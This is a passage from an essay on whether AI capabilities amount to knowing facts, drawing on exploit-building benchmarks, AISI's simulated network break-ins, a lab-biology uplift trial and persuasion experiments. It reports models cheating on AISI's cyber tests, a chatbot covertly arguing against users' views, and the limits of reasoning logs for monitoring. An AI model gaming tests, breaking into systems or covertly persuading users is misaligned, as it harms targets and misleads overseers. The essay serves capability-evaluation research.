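*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports a more direct experiment, in which networks first trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms. Particular kinds of sequence improved particular abilities in later algorithmic tasks. The sequences contain no facts about the world, so models can gain at least some abilities from material that a filter for dangerous facts would not target. The tasks were much simpler than hacking.

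### Giving a model written instructions

An easier way to add knowledge is to put it in a file. Many AI agents now use skill files, which they can open when a task calls for them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill of this sort as having four parts:

S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the condition for using the skill, π is what to do, T is when to stop, and R is the name and inputs by which an agent calls the skill. The instructions in π may be ordinary sentences, a program or a mixture. Weatherson's Bob was missing C when he failed to solve his puzzle.

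Jiang and colleagues cite results from the SkillsBench benchmark. Curated files, which someone had selected and checked, raised the share of tasks agents completed by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Files the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. A smaller model with curated files could do better than a larger model without them.

The first result shows that people can put a useful amount of know-how into text. But the text, like Pavese's program for multiplying, works only for a reader that can already carry out the steps. The result is therefore good evidence that facts and instructions can complete an ability, but weaker evidence that an ability consists only of facts and instructions.

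The second result doesn't prove that models, like the ball catchers, can't state what they can do. Jiang and colleagues' explanation partly supports that conclusion, since they think the models wrote down rules that were wrong or too specific. But a model might gain nothing from even a perfect description of its own methods, just as a grandmaster shouldn't expect to win more games after rereading her own chess book, because she already knew everything in it. The curated files could help because they contained things the models did not know. The gap between 16.2 and −1.3 may therefore measure what the models hadn't learned, rather than what they had learned but couldn't express.

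A fairer test would be to give one model's file to a weaker model. If the weaker model improved, the file must contain some of the stronger model's skill. If it didn't, the file might be bad, or the weaker model might be unable to carry out the steps it describes. Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by giving the same weaker model a file from a human expert.

For some tasks, a model can record a skill without describing it. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves the code that solved a new task so that it can run the code again. An agent could save a working exploit in the same way, and the record would be exact even if the agent could not explain how it found the attack.

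Another Minecraft example uses a file that supplies the order of steps more than new information. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) argue in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* that models often fail at long tasks despite knowing the relevant facts. A model may know what a diamond pickaxe is and still try to smelt a diamond when it should be mining one. Their remedy is a chart linking each goal to what it requires. A language model built the chart from 514 pages of a Minecraft wiki and 859 recipe files, and the agent receives the relevant part when it starts a task.

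Each arrow represents a fact, such as that an iron pickaxe requires iron ingots. The agent may well have known most of these facts already, but the chart presents them in the right order at the right time. A model also wrote the chart, which is another reason not to conclude from SkillsBench that models can't write useful instructions. This model had documents to work from, though, and Leung and colleagues warn that a model prone to putting steps in the wrong order may make the same mistakes when it writes the chart.

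Anyone can write such a file for a model whose weights are public, and can keep improving it long after release. A company that tests its model with only a basic description of the task could therefore underestimate what the model will do for a user with good instructions, even if every test answer was the best the model could give without them.

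## Testing by question and testing by performance: exploit building and laboratory work

A tester can learn about a model's abilities by asking it questions or by giving it a job to do. Questions have the advantage that a program can mark thousands of answers in minutes. Testers have tried both methods on exploit building and laboratory biology, and in both fields knowledge of the relevant facts has been a poor guide to who can do the work. These results are evidence against the view that knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts, because on that view a long enough list of questions should also reveal who has the skill.

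### Giving every model the same facts

When Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it wrote that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It shared the model with a group of technology companies for defensive work instead of releasing it to the public. At the time, no public test of exploit building was hard enough to measure what the model could do.

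Academics published two harder tests within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 now-repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The testers give a model a vulnerable copy of the program and the patch that repairs it, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw. The model then has 300 turns to build an exploit. An automated checker tests the result for 16 abilities, grouped into five levels that range from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses.

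All the models could trigger the flaws, but only the more recent ones got any further. Mythos Preview reached the top level for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model under the same conditions reached it for any. Every model in this test has both entries from the imagined log of a break-in, the goal and a correct judgment about a weakness, so a reader could not have told from those entries which model could reach the top level.

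An intellectualist can answer that the models differed in which other facts they knew, such as facts about how the browser works, and ExploitBench can't rule that out. One of the exploits is harder to explain this way. Seunghyun Lee, who built the test with David Brumley, had discussed the plan it used with the person who wrote a public exploit for the same flaw, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried the plan out without any public information on the technique. Because the two experts never tried it, nobody knows whether they could have made it work.

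The second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 repaired flaws and gives a model two hours for each. Mythos Preview gained unauthorised control through the intended flaw in 157 tasks, or 226 if successes through a different flaw are included. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 15 and 36. The lower figures are more useful for studying how models use a given fact, and the higher ones for judging the risk of break-ins, since it doesn't matter to a computer's owner which flaw the attacker used.

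A test of performance can turn into a test of memory once the answers are public. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have read about the older flaws in training. But the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the difference between the scores doesn't show how much of the 100% was recall.

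Anthropic's announcement attributes the ability to the models' level of coding skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a similar view from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, which sees skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general improvement in programming and working independently, and less as something companies train for. Consistent with this, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its skill at cyberattacks when Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of its training. A tester who looks only for specialist knowledge of hacking would therefore miss the general abilities that the skill comes from.

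### A network without a planted way in

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The network's designers had left a route through it for models to find.

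AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model can discover a route by itself. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The company's office, management and research systems are separate, and administrators have to use a dedicated workstation. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. Its instructions state only the goal, which is administrative control of the research systems.

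| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

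Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access than AISI had intended. AISI also lists changes that could improve the models' results, including larger budgets, better supporting software and a person to steer the model.

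Even with the extra access, the models had to work out for themselves how to get past defences that experts had reviewed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and failed every time.

### What the transcripts explain

AISI reports that the two Astra models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks. H.M. got better at tracing a star but could report nothing comparable, and ball catchers run to the right place while holding a false belief about how they do it. A model that writes down a guess about a system and then tests it is doing something closer to laboratory science, and a thought log would capture much of that work.

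Readers also have some reason to trust these entries more than Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried a 1. Haiku gave that explanation after finishing the sum, and nothing depended on whether it was true. A hypothesis in a transcript comes before the experiment, so a reader can check whether the experiment makes sense given that hypothesis. If a model writes that a service probably trusts a certain kind of request and then sends one, the action supports the entry. Written reasoning can still omit or misstate the model's motives.

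A stated hypothesis doesn't show why the model thought of it before the alternatives. Suppose a network offers 50 plausible leads, each takes an hour to check, and only one works. Someone who checks them in random order will need 25.5 hours on average, while someone who reliably puts the right lead among the first five will need at most 5. Their transcripts could contain the same 50 hypotheses with the same reasons and differ only in the order of the hypotheses. Weatherson's Bob also had the right idea stored in memory, but he never got to it.

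Something like this might explain why GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost three times as long as the other Astra model's, though both had the same perfect record. GPT-6 Astra may have chosen worse leads, made more mistakes in following good ones, or produced text more slowly. To tell these apart, researchers could mark each lead in the transcripts as useful or useless, then compare how soon each model reached the useful ones. They could also count what share of the actions followed from a stated hypothesis, which would give a rough measure of how much of the skill a log could hold.

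GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Many of those are probably text that the model read repeatedly, but the rest could still be far more than a person can read. AISI has released a tool called Transect to help evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. But if the model never put a decision into words, evaluators using such a tool will have no passage about it to select.

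### Questions about laboratory work

A language model can't physically do laboratory work, so testers of biological knowledge have mostly asked questions. The best-known attempt to test practical knowledge this way is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent model's results on the test, describes questions about laboratory methods and why an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions, 172 require looking at an image.

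In this format, a model must pick out every correct statement in a list, which makes guessing harder than in the four-option biology test that O'Brien and colleagues had to repair. With five statements there are 31 possible answers, not counting "none", so a random guess is right about 3% of the time.

Such questions test knowledge that people often call "tacit". If it is like the decisions that surgeons left out of their lessons, an expert can state it when asked, and so can write a question about it and mark the answer. But no expert can write an answer key for knowledge that nobody can state, so questions of this kind can't test it. The questions with images may come closest to doing so, since a virologist may recognise an unhealthy culture without being able to say how. Beam's developers tested it only on the questions without images.

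Leading models now outperform experts on several tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but Beam's report treats the virology score as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory to test whether this knowledge helps novices. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous topics.

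The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but nobody taught them biology or told them which materials to use. The tasks imitated the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three central tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble two pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

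| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The difference in growing cells was borderline statistically significant, and people with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers' best estimate was that AI help makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling.

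The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If AI had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the researchers would probably not have found a statistically significant difference.

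Part of the result fits the view that tacit knowledge matters more than book learning. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. Like the swimming instructor who pointed at a swimmer, a video shows the skill being performed, and these viewers could go straight to the bench and practise.

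But the details of the two tasks suggest otherwise. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn skills such as sterile technique directly from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it without one. AI also seemed to help most with this task. Both groups did badly at assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These were errors in text, and better facts would have helped. A newer model that makes fewer such mistakes could help novices more, even if nobody has found a way to describe in words how handling a pipette feels.

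Unlike in the exploit tests, the model in the trial also had the knowledge while somebody else did the work. In Ryle's example, a clever chess player gives a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of, and the opponent still loses. The loss doesn't show how well the adviser plays. Similarly, a novice's failure shows only that the relevant knowledge did not get across, not that the model lacked it. Novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells.

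*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices with AI help on computer-based tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Even a large benefit on those tasks would not show whether the same people could do the laboratory work. A trial that gave the same novices both the questions and the bench tasks would show how much of any benefit carries over to the laboratory.

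Every model in the laboratory trial dates from the summer of 2025 or earlier, several generations before GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, particularly now that newer systems make fewer errors with sequences. The trial is still strong evidence that a high score on questions can overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

### Why failure shows little

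If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, so a model that fails 98% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. One success may be enough for an exploit, and because a computer can check each attempt, the attacker needs no skill to pick out the one that works.

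Now suppose that a tester gives a model 50 tries and it fails every time. The true rate need not be zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which 50 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So although every attempt failed, the test rules out only success rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. It can't exclude a model that succeeds 5.8% of the time. The chance of that model failing a hundred times in a row is 0.05², or 0.25%, so an attacker with a hundred tries would have a 99.75% chance of getting in.

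More testing narrows the range slowly. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, a tester would need about 58,000 tries without a success. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those tries would cost nearly $10 million. Successes are far more informative. Twelve successes in twelve tries put the true success rate above 78% with the same confidence, at least for that network under those conditions.

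mythos.one's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* describes Opus 4.6 as having a near-0% success rate at building exploits, because it produced a working one for Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. If "several hundred" means 400, the rate for Opus 4.6 was 0.5%. An attacker with 1,000 independent tries at that rate would have more than a 99% chance of success.

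These figures assume that tries are independent, which can make them much too high. If the model can always exploit two flaws out of every hundred and can never exploit the others, its average success rate is still 2%, but an attacker with one particular target would gain nothing by retrying. An attacker willing to rob any company could try a hundred different targets and still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Test reports would be more useful if they gave the results for each task as well as the average.

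In laboratory work, by contrast, an attempt can take days and use up materials, and beginners may not be able to tell what went wrong. The novices in the trial could repeat a task as often as they liked, but eight weeks was too short for a hundred attempts at producing a virus.

Long tasks also hide ability when testers record only complete successes. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and the model can't go back after a mistake. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will finish 0.9³² ≈ 3% of its attempts. At 98% a step, it will finish 52%. The testers will see a large jump in ability, though the model has improved by only 8 percentage points at each step. Counting completed steps, as AISI and the laboratory team both did, would give earlier warning. Even then, as The Decoder notes of AISI's tests, the results can't show whether a model lacks hacking skill or just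 can't keep to a long plan.

Results on easy tasks don't reliably predict results on hard ones either. The security company Irregular tests models on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through Zero Energy, solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, the top category. Chance may account for some of this pattern, but difficulty for people evidently doesn't quite match difficulty for these models. A tester who gave up on GPT-5.6 Sol after it failed most of the easy challenges would have missed its successes on the hard ones.

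### Bringing out the best performance

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, and small changes to it can matter a good deal. When Cheng and colleagues published their results in May 2026, only one model other than Mythos Preview had reached ExploitBench's top level. It did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, and only with proprietary supporting software. One version of ExploitBench prompts models that stop early to continue. AISI has found that standard tests limit how much computing an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears.

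Ryle's account of skill explains why testers should take this trouble. He compared a skill to the brittleness of glass, and a glass that has spent years in a padded box is no less brittle for being whole. If the comparison is right, failure in one set of circumstances shows only that those circumstances didn't bring the skill out. Let c stand for a set of circumstances, including the prompt, the tools and the budget, and let C be all the sets that matter. Then

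P(success | c_test) ≤ max over c in C of P(success | c)

The left side is what a single test measures, apart from chance variation, and the right side is what a company needs to know before it releases the model to millions of people, some of whom will find circumstances in which it performs better than it did for the testers.

Deciding what belongs in C is difficult. Nearly anything breaks under enough force, but that doesn't make everything brittle. Likewise, almost any model can produce an exploit if the prompt contains a finished one to copy. A sensible C would include whatever an attacker could realistically supply, such as public documents, common tools, a few thousand dollars of computing and, for a model with public weights, further training. It would exclude help that already amounts to having the skill. The line between the two isn't sharp, and it moves as tools improve.

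A newer version of Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to interpret an earlier failure. It was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated attack of that period, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. Even if the earlier version had failed Cooling Tower ten times, its true success rate could have been as high as 26%. The extra training may have added the ability or brought out one that was mostly there already, and the scores don't show which.

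Successes need checking too. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability, and a model that cheated may not have the skill. ExploitBench checks for luck, much as Ryle would have checked the soldier's bull's-eye, by replaying the more advanced exploits under varied conditions. An exploit that happened to fit one case will fail in the others.

### What testers should do, and what OpenAI's framework requires

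A follower of Ryle would want more variety than Zero Energy provides. Twelve runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into one network from one starting point, but we would learn more about its skill from runs on twelve different networks. Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge are also a reason to test models on varied cases, because a model with one component for a whole family of flaws should do well on new members of that family, while one that has memorised each case should not. The rebuilt ExploitBench is a rough test for this difference.

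On Pavese's view, testers should break a task into operations and find out which of them the model can already perform. ExploitBench's 16 abilities come close to that, and so does the laboratory team's record of steps. Intellectualists in general have a reason to keep asking questions. If a model fails, testers can find out which relevant facts it doesn't know, supply them and try again. If it then succeeds, it had lacked knowledge that an attacker could look up.

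OpenAI's rules judge the most serious cyber risks by performance. Under its Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI describes it, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Neither condition refers to what the model knows or believes. Zero Energy closely resembles the second condition, except that it is a simulation. AISI said its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

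Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level", and it scaled up its testing of safeguards without waiting for proof. This was reasonable, because a company might never act if it took a few dozen failed attempts as reassurance, and would act too late if it waited for tests to show the ability conclusively.

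Both conditions describe a model working by itself. A model could fail to meet them and still turn a mediocre attacker into a competent one, for example by suggesting which lead to try first. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Measuring this would take a trial like the laboratory one, with computers instead of cell cultures and enough people to detect a doubling.

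## Experiments on persuasion

An argument, unlike an exploit, works only if it changes someone's mind, so researchers have to test it on people. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of AISI explains that software can spot persuasive arguments in a model's output, but their effect depends on the reader and what they already believe.

A model might be persuasive because of the facts it states or what it knows about its audience, and a log of its beliefs and goals could include both. It might also have a practised skill in choosing and phrasing its replies that the log doesn't include.

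### Facts and audience

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and then rated it again. The discussions lasted nine minutes on average.

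The team gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, were less persuasive than those told only to persuade. The team also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

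Information about the individual listener helped much less. Giving some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, education and politics, added only 0.4 points. Argyle et al. (2025) likewise found little evidence that tailored messages persuade much better than a single generic one. These comparisons don't test the effect of what a model knows about people in general, because it has that knowledge whether or not it is told about the listener.

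The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people, because a Llama model told to make information up made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could both raise and lower people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that an instruction to say only accurate things sharply reduced their ability to raise it. The two results may differ because either side of a debate about taxes can cite plenty of true facts, while a model defending a false conspiracy theory has few to cite.

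A model doesn't have to believe the claims it makes, so a log of its beliefs could omit some of the material it uses to persuade. Evidence also suggests that facts alone are not enough to persuade people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT models substantially less persuasive.

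### Champion debaters at human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

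The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test how much this difference mattered, the team tried improving the debaters and slowing down the AI.

In the first experiment, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Taken alone, this result looks like evidence of a hidden skill, because the debaters had seen the AI's words and still couldn't match its results.

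The experiment with a slower AI suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the coached debaters may have understood what the AI was doing but been unable to type that fast. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6. If the AI had a special way of phrasing things, it was not enough to beat experts at the same speed and length.

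The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation. The coached debaters had added about 1.6 claims, a 54% increase, which implies a total of fewer than five. They were as persuasive as the AI with less than half as many claims, so they were probably doing something else well, such as picking better arguments. In the team's analysis, people were slightly more persuasive than AI at a given number of claims, but the difference was not statistically significant.

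A link between claims and persuasion also doesn't show how claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade people a little, that more claims make it more likely that one suits the listener, or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A model could produce all three effects without having any view about which one is persuading people.

The AI was also better at getting people to act. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. Canvassers with professional fundraising experience increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But the researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research. Some of the knowledge of what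 persuades donors therefore came from people and was visible in the prompt.

### Rewarding whatever works

The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive through further training. One method was imitation. The team trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage, and the models became more accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The other method used a reward model, a second network that scores the first one's replies:

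1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations, along with how far each participant's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict this movement from a conversation up to any given point.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

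If d is the dialogue so far, c₁ to c_k are the possible replies and R is the predicted change in opinion, the participant sees

c* = the c_i with the highest R(d, c_i)

This raised the persuasiveness of two Llama models by 2.3 points on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with a version of GPT-4o. The gain for models that AI companies had already trained extensively was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies were too much alike. A standard result about picking the best of several random draws shows why that would matter:

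average gain ≈ r · s · m_k

Here s is how much the possible replies vary in their true effect, r is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and those true effects, and m_k depends only on the number of replies. If the effects follow a bell curve, m_k is about 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 replies to 20 therefore increases the gain by only 15%, while halving s halves the gain.

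Hackenburg and colleagues stress that the replies chosen by the reward model contained more information, but the increase was small. For the Llama models, it was 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, this would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain, or 15%. For the companies' models in the last experiment, 0.32 extra claims would account for about 0.1 points of a 0.8-point gain. The 0.3 figure comes from comparing different instructions, and a claim may be worth more in a conversation that has few of them. Still, most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the number of claims. This is the best evidence in these experiments for skill in choosing what to say and how to phrase it.

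The skill was in the reward model, which chose among the replies. The model that wrote them had unchanged weights, so a log of its attitudes while it was writing could look just like a log of the ordinary model. The reward model's log might contain the judgment that reply 7 will move this person by three points. Like the judgment about the queen in Chalmers's chess log, that entry would record only the result of the skill.

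A developer could also use the scores to change the persuading model's own weights, a method called reinforcement learning. In a simple version, each change is proportional to

(R − R̄) · ∇ log P(c | d)

P(c | d) is the probability that the model gives reply c after dialogue d, ∇ log P shows which changes to the weights would make that reply more likely, and R̄ is the average reward. Training makes replies with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that ending a reply with a question helps persuade people. Training will then strengthen the habit even if the model has no belief about questions, because the formula doesn't depend on why a reply worked. Training could also lead the model to form such a belief, or a detailed picture of its listener, if that increased its reward. Rewarding outcomes can therefore build a skill without a corresponding belief, but researchers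 would have to look inside the model to know whether that had happened.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) investigates whether reinforcement learning can improve persuasion, using Llama 3.1 8B as the listener. This is much cheaper than paying thousands of people, but a model trained this way learns what persuades Llama, which may not persuade people.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

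A company that wanted to influence its users would have to do so during conversations about other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began quietly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation openly aimed at changing their minds.

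The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.

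Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely got to make its case. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in that group raised a person's chance of getting at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. The effect on people who got a message because of the experiment is therefore about

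0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Timing may explain some of the remaining difference, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people whose chats had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the same calculation gives 0.14, though these people may have differed from the others in other ways. Persuasion also faded in the debater study, where the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later.

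The remaining difference probably comes from the messages themselves. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 per open one. Users who probably had more openings for the topic received more than twice as many covert messages as those with few, but were no more persuaded, so additional passing remarks don't seem to have the effect of a full argument.

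All of this counts against the idea that models can change people's minds through subtle phrasing that nobody notices. Eight weeks of everyday chat was plenty of time for such an ability to show, but it had little effect, and users were a little more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and told it to be restrained. They did not train it on what had persuaded earlier users, which is how a model would be most likely to learn effective phrasing.

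The experiment also shows how much a measure of ability depends on elicitation. In a separate test, the two models behind the chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one conversation. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the striking results of such studies have not carried over to the real world. Even if so, this would not show that the models lack the ability. The situation of a scammer who already has someone's attention is more like the open conversation than the covert one.

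### Predicting what will persuade

If a model persuades by applying knowledge of what works, it should be able to predict which messages will work. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate Americans answering the questions in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as forecasts by people. The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

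However, GPT-4 only had to answer as if it were various Americans. The researchers worked out the effects by comparing its answers to different messages, so it did not have to state which message would work. The knowledge is in the model in some form, but GPT-4 used it by playing roles. An actor can similarly play a convincing sceptic without being able to explain what sceptics find convincing.

Models did much worse when researchers asked them to judge particular arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments about whether an argument would change a belief with the argument's actual effect on people, and every model agreed only slightly with the human results. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and to whether an argument stayed on topic, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement. A model trained to persuade another model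 could learn the same mistakes about what persuades people.

The two results are compatible because predicting the average response of a large group is easier than predicting whether one person will change their mind, just as an insurer can forecast the number of car accidents without knowing who will have one. A model may also have useful information that it doesn't combine correctly. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), models rated online arguments on qualities such as how interesting they were, and a separate classifier learned from real outcomes how to use the ratings to predict which arguments would succeed.

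A direct test would have one model write 12 replies and choose the one it expected to be most persuasive. Researchers could then compare its choices with random ones in conversations with real people. If its replies were highly persuasive but its choices were no better than chance, its ability would not depend on any judgment it could report about what works. If it chose as well as the reward model did, a log could include its judgments about which replies would persuade people, though perhaps not the reasons for them.

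A model may be very good at persuading people while knowing little about their beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that in an open-ended conversation, a model can succeed either by working out what the listener thinks or by using memorised rhetoric that works on most people. A tester could distinguish the two by giving the model listeners whose beliefs differ so that an argument that persuades one fails on another.

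### Reading a persuasive conversation from the inside

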